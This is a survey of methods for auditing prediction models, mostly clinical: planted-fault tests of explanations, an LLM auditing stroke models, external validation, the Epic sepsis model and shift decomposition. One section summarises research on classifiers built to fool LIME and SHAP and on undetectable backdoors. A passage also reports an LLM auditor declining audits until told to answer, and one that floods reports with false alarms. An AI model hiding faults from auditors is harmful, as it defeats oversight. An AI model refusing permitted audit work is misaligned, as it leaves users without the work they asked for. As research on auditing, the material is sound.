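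The records can't show what the correct effect of asthma would be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing readable models, deletes the asthma effect and calls this a conservative edit, since one could argue that the risk should go up. It also uses the tool to smooth out a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. That rise may be an accident of the data or reflect a change in how hospitals treat the very old, and finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments. For asthma, the obvious experiment is to withhold intensive care from some of the patients, which no hospital could ethically do.

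## Whether the diagnostics find real faults

A diagnostic that finds nothing wrong with a model is reassuring only if it would have found a fault had there been one. An ordinary audit can't show this, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults to compare with the findings. Researchers therefore build a known fault into a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it finds it. They also give the auditor untouched models, to count how often the auditor reports faults that aren't there.

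### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used this design in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) to test heat maps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. In one experiment they trained a network on photographs in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest behind it. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background. The heat maps highlighted the background, but they were little help with another fault, wrong labels on 10% of the training images, because the map for a mislabelled image looked much as it did when the label was right.

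The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings with the three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on the background. Some participants still recommended this faulty model. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

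A harder test is whether people can find a fault they don't know to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three shortcuts in models that read X-rays or recognise dog breeds: a small hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for instance, every training X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag. To confirm that a model used the tag, the team added it to images the model put in other classes and counted how many moved to the tagged class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

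This confirmation step is an invariance test that needs only queries, and it settles whether a model relies on the tag if the tester already suspects it. The heat maps were less clear. On tagged bone-age images, the maps of faulty models had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a tester could easily judge a sound model faulty. On images without the tag, the maps did not reveal the fault. They also failed to show reliance on the blur, even to a tester who knew about it.

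The team then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. SmoothGrad produces a heat map, TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept such as "hospital tag", and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median recommendation, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

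| Explanation shown | Sound model, blind | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, blind | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No blind group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected it, and its members also thought less of the sound model.

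*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, from the same year, disputes the general conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already proposed a shared collection of faulty models for such tests and cautioned that the results of current evaluations might not hold in real use.

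### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, applied the design to models trained on real patients. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries. They trained models on the 11,749 earliest patients, using 25 facts recorded at entry, to predict death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they fitted a logistic regression, a readable additive model, boosted trees and a neural network. These eight clean models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794 on later patients.

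They then made three flawed copies of each clean model, one for each kind of flaw. If f(x) is the model's prediction as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the flawed copy returns

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

- **Under-predicted subgroup.** δ is −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 and having a particular type of stroke. This turns a risk of 50% into 27%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients.
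- **Reversed risk factor.** δ is −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value. If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8 in the clean model, it lowers them by 0.8 in the copy.
- **Implausible step.** δ is +1 or −1 above a random cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke, for example above a systolic pressure of 179.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could write and run code that sent invented patients to a model and received log-odds back, but it had no weights, patient records or outcomes. The prompt asked it to describe the model, list its problems, and list any relationships that a doctor would not expect. It did not mention that anyone had planted anything. A program judged the replies by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run. A reported subgroup R counted as the planted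 subgroup G, for example, if it gave the right direction with at least half the true size and

$$\frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|} \ge 0.5.$$

Blinding a program that can run code takes some care. In a review before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that error messages exposed the layer that added the flaw, and removed it from the messages. They also checked the logs and found no attempt to look inside the tool during the query-only audits.

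Each model had three separate audits. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%. The three runs on a model always agreed, however, so they carry no more information than one. With n runs in total, m runs per model and a correlation ρ between them, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1 + 2 \times 1} = 24,$$

which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, of a factor with an average effect of 0.29 in the clean model. The other reversed factors had effects of at least 0.44.

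A fault's rarity among patients was less of an obstacle to finding it. In one boosted-tree model, the planted fault reversed the effect of unconsciousness and changed the prediction for only 1% of patients, yet the auditor found it in all three runs. This makes sense because an auditor that invents its own patients can include as many unconscious ones as it needs.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. It searched for subgroups, checked the direction of ten established risk factors and looked for the largest jump in each continuous input. The comparison with the language model favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it the list of risk factors. The language model had to supply that medical knowledge and design its own search, although its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw.

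The result is therefore strong evidence about large faults of kinds the auditor was told about. It is much weaker evidence about cases where nobody has said what to look for, as with Adebayo's blind participants, or the doctors who feared that the pneumonia network contained other patterns like the one for asthma. The experiment also used only one auditor and one dataset, which is public and may have been in the auditor's training data.

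### False alarms

The same auditor was poor at distinguishing sound models from flawed ones. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and it averaged more problems per run on clean models (17.3) than on flawed ones (10.0). Most of the reported problems were abrupt steps, and the totals were highest for boosted trees and the readable additive model, which both predict in steps by construction.

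Across all the query-only runs, 1,089 reports were specific enough for a program to check against the model. A report passed if, on average, the model showed the feature in the stated direction with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Reports that matched a planted flaw passed automatically. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They then sorted the failures by what the model actually did.

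| Kind of report | Checked | Passed | Real, but under 0.25 | True only for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports thus described small features that the model did have. In 164 reports, 15% of those checked, the program could not find the described feature. This sorting is more lenient towards the auditor than the original rule, and Liu and Yang chose its thresholds after seeing the results.

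Reports of a wrong direction seem the least reliable. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were of planted reversals, so at most one of the other 92 passed. A hospital that acted on these reports without checking them would mostly be correcting effects that already pointed the right way on average.

The order of the list was more useful than its length. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first. Suppose a hospital rejects a model whenever the first problem on the list passes the program's check. On these figures it would reject at least 94% of flawed models, but also 25% of clean ones, because the first problem passed in 6 of the 24 clean runs. If one model in ten has a flaw of this kind, only about three in ten of the rejected models would have one. (Some of the others may deserve rejection anyway. "Clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw in them.)

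A flexible model learns noise as well as real medical relationships, so an accurate description of the model can also be wrong about patients. The auditor listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge. Only 68 of them, or 11%, held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary regression scan of the training data did better, at 28%, although with a shorter list of its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that failed a check on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%.

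### Scoring the explanations themselves

Liu and Yang also had the auditor write a surrogate for each model. These surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an additive surrogate that an analyst would typically fit. The auditor's surrogates were long, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so they are easier to test than to read.

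A surrogate can get a high score of this kind and still miss a fault. For example, a planted fault that shifts the log-odds by −1 in a subgroup with 6% of patients contributes a variance of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2, a surrogate that omits the shift but is otherwise perfect still has an R² of 0.97.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the same kind of score to compare standard explanation methods. They reason that a description of how a model uses its inputs should allow someone to rebuild its predictions. For each input j they take the curve c_j that the method gives, centre it at zero and add the curves up:

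$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant α₀ is fitted, so any success is due to the explanation. SHAP and LIME give numbers for individual cases rather than curves, so the team averages those numbers over cases with similar values of the input.

On 13 real datasets with four kinds of model, the rebuilt predictions had an average R² against the model's own predictions of 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. The ranking depends on how the inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent, and SHAP was slightly worse in simulations with independent inputs. Partial dependence loses this advantage when inputs are correlated. They suggest, but did not test, that its larger losses occur because it queries the model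 where there are no data. They left out one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly there for one model that it dominated the averages. That was reasonable for a comparison of averages, but a validator would want to know about such a failure.

They then tested six measures of explanation quality, including their own, by deliberately damaging explanations. In the most severe version they shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but matched them to the wrong input values. A useful measure should give the original a better score.

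| Quality measure | Share of comparisons in which it preferred the original to the shuffled version |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% |
| Accuracy of the rebuilt predictions | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 28.3% |

The last three did worse than chance. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and random damage tends to exaggerate a few inputs. A vendor can therefore report an excellent sparseness score for a wrong explanation. The damage was to curves, which may suit the team's own measure, but a measure still shouldn't score the shuffled version higher than the original.

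### Models built to pass the test

In all these experiments the model did nothing to hide its fault. A vendor with something to lose might build one that does.

The best-known demonstration that a biased classifier can fool diagnostics is *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019). Both methods query the classifier on artificial cases, so it can produce innocuous outputs for those cases while discriminating against real people. *SHLIME* (2025), which attempts a defence, reproduces figures in which biased classifiers on the COMPAS data fool both methods.

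A tester who suspects concealment can use cases that the model can't distinguish from real ones, such as real records with one plausible change, and compare the results with logs of the model's decisions in use. Realistic cases miss accidental faults in regions without data, so the tester also needs unusual queries.

Diagnostics also have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that the maker of a model can hide a trigger in it that changes its predictions on demand. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the original and altered models could not feasibly compute an input on which they differ. For certain kinds of network, they proved that even a tester with the weights and the training data could not tell whether a trigger was there. These results concern what a skilled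 and malicious maker could do, and they don't suggest that such triggers are common.

Cen and Alur say one advantage of query access is that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the system handles the auditor's queries the same way as other users' queries.

### Query access against access to weights

Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. Queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. With access to the weights, auditors can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. They can also check whether the network represents a particular concept. If nothing in a chatbot's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is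 better evidence that it doesn't flatter either group than any number of sample conversations. Briefly retraining a model on new examples can also bring out harmful abilities that its developer suppressed but didn't remove.

The 2026 audits found little benefit from giving the auditor a model's weights. When Liu and Yang gave it the weights of the two clean neural networks, its surrogates had an R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 with queries alone. This comparison measures only how well the auditor described the models. Liu and Yang did not try weights on any of the flawed stroke models, so the audits don't show whether weights help detect faults.

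An earlier, very small experiment by the same team did compare detection. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and left many deaths among women farmers over 65 out of the training labels, as can happen when families take dying patients home. The resulting network gave this group log-odds of death that were 1.60 too low. The same language model, with a tool for running calculations, identified the group in all three runs with access to the weights and all three with queries only. On a control network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none with queries only.

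Being able to calculate mattered more. Without the tool, and with the weights printed in the prompt, the auditor declined all three audits of the biased network under its default instruction. When told to give its best answer anyway, it found the group in two of three runs, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang also describe an audit by Nusrat and Nusrat in which another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 16 of 18 planted flaws in small radiotherapy-planning networks from the weights alone. Weights were more useful than queries in that audit, but the auditor had few queries and no means of calculation. Liu and Yang conclude that the result depends on how many queries and how much computation the auditor is allowed, which fits both sets of findings.

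Their evidence comes from small models with at most 25 inputs, honest owners and nearly unlimited queries. Casper and colleagues draw mostly on image and language models, which have far too many possible inputs to explore, and a rare trigger can lie anywhere among them. The two positions seem compatible, because query access and a good search will probably find most large faults in a hospital risk score on tabular data, whereas the case for access to the weights is much stronger for a language model. Even then, access to the weights doesn't guarantee that faults will be found. SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions all use a network's internals, and they did not help the blinded participants in Adebayo's study to reject faulty models.

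Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the developer's own test results. None of the 2026 experiments tested how useful this access is, but for medical models it may be more useful than access to the weights. Hagmann and colleagues needed surrogates to work out that a network had learned the formula behind its own labels. They would have learned this at the start from a description of how the developers made those labels. An auditor who knows that a hospital's records miss deaths at home also knows which patients to query first.

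## Testing on populations the model was not trained on

Querying a model with invented patients can reveal strange responses, but not how often the model will be wrong about a particular hospital's real patients. Measuring that requires running the model on patients from outside the source of the training data and comparing its predictions with what happened to them. At the first hospital, it took an invented patient to tell models A and B apart, but at the second, counting their errors is enough to distinguish them.

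External validation is geographic if the patients come from another place and temporal if they come from another period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no number of good results justifies calling a model validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

### Why one good result does not transfer

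The AUC depends on how varied the patients are, even for a model that predicts every patient's true risk. If half of the patients have a risk of 90% and half a risk of 10%, such a model has an AUC of 0.90. If the risks are 60% and 40%, its AUC is 0.60, although its predictions are just as correct. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the models' development data and 0.64 on outside data, which came mostly from clinical trials, where patients tend to resemble one another. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop had little to do with faults in the models.

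Calibration usually varies more than discrimination. Researchers tested one model that predicts death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval (the range to expect in a new group) of 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting this model could therefore find that it predicts anywhere from about half to more than four times as many deaths as occur.

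Differences in how a variable was measured are hard to see in a spreadsheet. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on which clinician had asked. The clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and they also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement at the new hospital doesn't necessarily improve predictions, because the model was trained on less careful measurements.

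A model's calibration can also worsen over time in the setting where it is already used. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate. A model will also appear to overestimate risk if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths.

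In general terms, the argument resembles the philosophical problem of induction, but the prediction intervals make it practical. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model at many sites and reporting the spread of results, validating it locally before a hospital uses it, and checking it regularly afterwards. Developers with data from several sites can start testing earlier by repeatedly fitting the model to all sites but one and testing it on the one left out. Van Calster and colleagues also question some journals' demand for "an external validation", since it may encourage researchers to report a single favourable setting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that people wrongly read "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

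### Shortcuts in X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers trained many networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking the positive and negative images from different collections. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that such networks relied partly on features that identified the collection, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals.

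Researchers found a similar fault in a network for detecting hip fractures without using data from a new hospital. The network learned from 17,587 X-rays and had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out patients. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. The network seems to have learned much more about which patients get urgent scans, and on which scanners, than about what fractures look like. A test at another hospital could have missed this if that hospital also sent its urgent cases to a particular scanner.

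### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a model performing worse than expected outside the population it was trained on is a sepsis prediction tool. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News, and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The tool was a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, but Epic kept it proprietary.

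*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. One of the study's authors told the university's health policy institute, IHPI, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

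Timing mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospitalisations to score the same model at the same hospital in three ways.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
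| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Before any such order, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient (4.9% of all hospitalisations). An early cut-off also leaves the model with less data, so the low AUC may not be due entirely to its reliance on doctors. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations by different teams.

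In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees and is tuned by each hospital system on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was higher than the old version's at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows how much the sites differed when each used the alert threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

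| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which would explain why it did worse at the two sites with only large referral hospitals. These AUCs count one score per hospital stay. When the team tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.86. The model was already in use,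 so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which would inflate its measured performance.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. With the definition that the model was trained on, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of encounters were emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis, and such easy cases raise an overall AUC. Using only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures hardly changed the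 results, so the new version appears to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. However, using only scores up to the first lactate test also cut the AUC to 0.75.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

A model can do worse at a new hospital because the mix of cases differs or because the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Suppose that at its original hospital, a model misclassifies 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and 80% of cases are easy. Its error there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At a new hospital, half of the cases are easy and the error is 18%. If only the mix had changed, the error would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The mix therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 10 extra percentage points, and the changed relation accounts for the other 5.5. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes this as the standard two-way split.

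However, the answer depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the new hospital's error rates are 8% for easy cases and 28% for hard ones, which average 18%. Changing the error rates first, while keeping the old mix, gives 12%, so the relation accounts for 4 points and the mix for 6. The split also can't be calculated if the new hospital treats a kind of patient the old one never saw, because there is no old error rate for such patients.

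Cai and colleagues deal with both difficulties by comparing the two hospitals only on the patients they have in common. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, with densities p and q, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the expected loss for a patient with inputs x at each hospital. They define a shared distribution S, which is dense only where both p and q are:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

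The drop in performance is then the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}.$$

In the example, S contains 68% easy and 32% hard cases.

| Patients | Error rates | Average error | Change (points) |
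|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old | 8.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 9.8% | +1.8 |
| Shared | New | 14.3% | +4.6 |
| New hospital | New | 18.0% | +3.7 |

The changes add up to 10 before rounding. The mix now accounts for 5.4 points in total and the relation for 4.6, a split that lies between the two earlier answers.

With real data nobody knows p and q, but a classifier can stand in for them:

1. Pool the inputs from both hospitals and train a classifier to tell which hospital each patient came from. With equal numbers from each, let π(x) be its probability that patient x came from the new hospital.
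2. Weight each old patient by π(x) and each new patient by 1 − π(x). Patients who could have come from either hospital then count most, relative to how common they are.
3. Compute the weighted average loss in each group. These are the two middle rows of the table, and ordinary averages give the other two.

The method needs outcomes from the new hospital, though far fewer than training a new model would require. The terms also help in choosing a remedy. When Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, its accuracy on the general population was 66%, and the method attributed the drop mainly to unfamiliar cases. Adding data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented the young, the term for familiar but hard cases was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

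For the model trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland, the method attributed the drop in accuracy to a change in how employment relates to the inputs. Cai and colleagues had deliberately caused this change by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are better educated on average, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. A large middle term can therefore mean that an input is missing, even if the outcome depends on the same factors in the same way in both places.

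The decomposition can also explain why a remedy failed. One popular technique trains an image network so that its internal features look alike on old and new data. On satellite photographs, this reduced the loss of accuracy from unfamiliar features, but the relation between features and outcomes then differed more between old and new data, and overall accuracy did not improve.

More recent methods give more detail within each term. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds confidence intervals and doesn't require analysts to know how the variables affect one another, but it assumes that the old and new inputs overlap. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* finds subgroups in which performance fell a lot, after an expert sets the smallest group size and the smallest drop that matter.

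### Worst-case subgroups

An average can also hide a bad result within a single hospital. Testers usually look at a few groups they have thought of in advance, such as men and women, and may never look at, say, older women with diabetes. Worst-case subgroup performance removes the need to choose. It is the highest average loss over every possible group that makes up at least a share α of the population. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) lets the tester choose the variables Z that may define a group. If μ(Z) is the expected loss given those variables, then

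$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The formula gives the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of cases.

In the example, the worst 20% of the old hospital's patients are the hard cases, with an error of 20%. The worst 40% are all the hard cases plus an equal number of easy ones, with an error of 12.5%. The new hospital has the same even mix of hard and easy cases, so its error would also have been 12.5% if only the mix had changed. A worst-case figure from one hospital therefore covers other hospitals whose patients are a different mix of the same kinds. It doesn't cover the 5.5 points of error from a changed relation, or any kind of patient the first hospital lacks.

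The tester can also set a limit on acceptable error and find how small a group can be before its error might exceed that limit. If the limit is 10%, the answer here is 60% of patients, since the worst 60% have an error of exactly 10% and any smaller group can exceed it. That is a poor result, because the model's error can be unacceptable in a group that includes more than half of the patients.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Z. If groups may depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, the worst 8% of the old hospital's patients are the ones the model got wrong, so the error is 100% and every imperfect model fails the test. If Z contains only sex, the measure is again just a comparison of men and women. *Beyond Average Performance* (2021) instead describes, in readable form, the regions where a black-box classifier's performance departs from its average, so that users can avoid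 relying on it there.

Small groups give unreliable results, however the tester finds them. Among 1,397 women admitted from obstetrics in the study by Dutta and colleagues, there was one case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The model's AUC was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under the other, with published 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.78 to 0.81. Because each AUC depends on a single case, those intervals can't reflect how much it would vary with a different case. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) also got unreliable results for small patient groups. None of the training methods it tested consistently did better than ordinary training for the worst-off group. It also notes that outcomes in some groups are harder for any model to predict, so a low score for a group doesn't by itself prove that a better model exists.

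### Testing for strong calibration

Strong calibration for every combination of inputs cannot be achieved in practice, but a hospital can still ask whether the model is badly wrong for any group of patients. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 20%, but the true risk is 19% for nine patients in ten and 29% for the rest. The model is perfectly calibrated on average, and its calibration plot would show a single point on the diagonal.

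Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test for such groups. The tester sets a tolerance δ, and the poorly calibrated group is

$$A_\delta = \{x : |\hat p(x) - p_0(x)| > \delta\},$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's prediction and $p_0$ the true risk. With a tolerance of 5 points, the group in the example is the tenth of patients with a risk of 29%. To look for patients whose risk the model underestimates, the test goes as follows:

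1. Split the patients with known outcomes into two parts. On one part, train several models to predict from the inputs by how much each patient's risk exceeds the tolerated value, $\hat p_\delta = \hat p + \delta$.
2. Sort the remaining patients by this predicted excess, largest first.
3. Go down the list and add up the real excesses, $Y - \hat p_\delta$, each multiplied by its predicted excess. Record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
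4. Simulate new outcomes for the same patients as if every true risk were exactly $\hat p_\delta$, and repeat step 3 many times. If the real maximum is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that a poorly calibrated group exists.

The test works because it sorts the patients. In the example, the 400 affected patients out of 4,000 should have 116 events, 16 more than the tolerated 100. If they come first in the list, the unweighted total rises to 16 and then falls to −200 by the end, because everyone else has fewer events than the tolerance allows. A test that used only the final total would miss this excess. Even in the ideal order, the peak of 16 isn't overwhelming evidence, since chance alone would typically move the count in a group of 400 by about 9.

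Feng and colleagues applied the test to a random forest that predicted death within a year, trained on 250,000 patients of a San Francisco hospital. With a tolerance of 2.5 points and up to 8,000 test patients, the test's detection rate for underestimated risks reached 100% over repeated random splits, more than five times the rate of the other tests they tried. The patients whose risk the model underestimated were mainly those under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. The team also found that a different kind of model was better at finding the random forest's errors than a second random forest, since the original had already extracted most of what that method can find.

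A result of "no group found" does not prove that the model is sound, because the test starts by assuming soundness and can miss a small group or a modest error. In the San Francisco audit, the test also searched only for groups that can be described by demographic variables and the model's prediction.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

All of these methods need outcomes for the new patients, so a hospital checking a prediction of one-year mortality has to wait a year. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's error on new data from the inputs and predictions alone.

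No method can estimate a model's error on a new population without outcome data unless it makes an assumption. Two hospitals could have patients with identical inputs but opposite outcomes. If the model's error is 20% at the first, it is 80% at the second. Without outcomes, the data from the two hospitals are the same, so any method gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate is off by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of them. Real hospitals are never exact opposites, but a milder version is common. In the easy-and-hard example, the new hospital's inputs are compatible with both an error of 12.5% and the true error of 18%.

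**Importance weighting** uses the old patients, whose outcomes are known, and weights each by q(x)/p(x) so that the weighted group resembles the new patients. In the example, it gives 12.5%. It assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the common assumption of performance estimation. It also requires the old patients to include every kind of patient found among the new ones.

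**Error predictors** learn from data that the tester has deliberately corrupted. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues ask the user to list likely errors, such as missing values or swapped columns. They corrupt labelled test data in those ways, run the black box on it, and record the model's accuracy and percentiles of its outputs. They then train a regression to predict accuracy from the percentiles. In tests with two models, three datasets and four kinds of corruption, the predicted accuracy was usually within about 0.01 of the actual accuracy. The method assumes that the real problem resembles one the user listed, and the team leave unfamiliar kinds of shift to future work.

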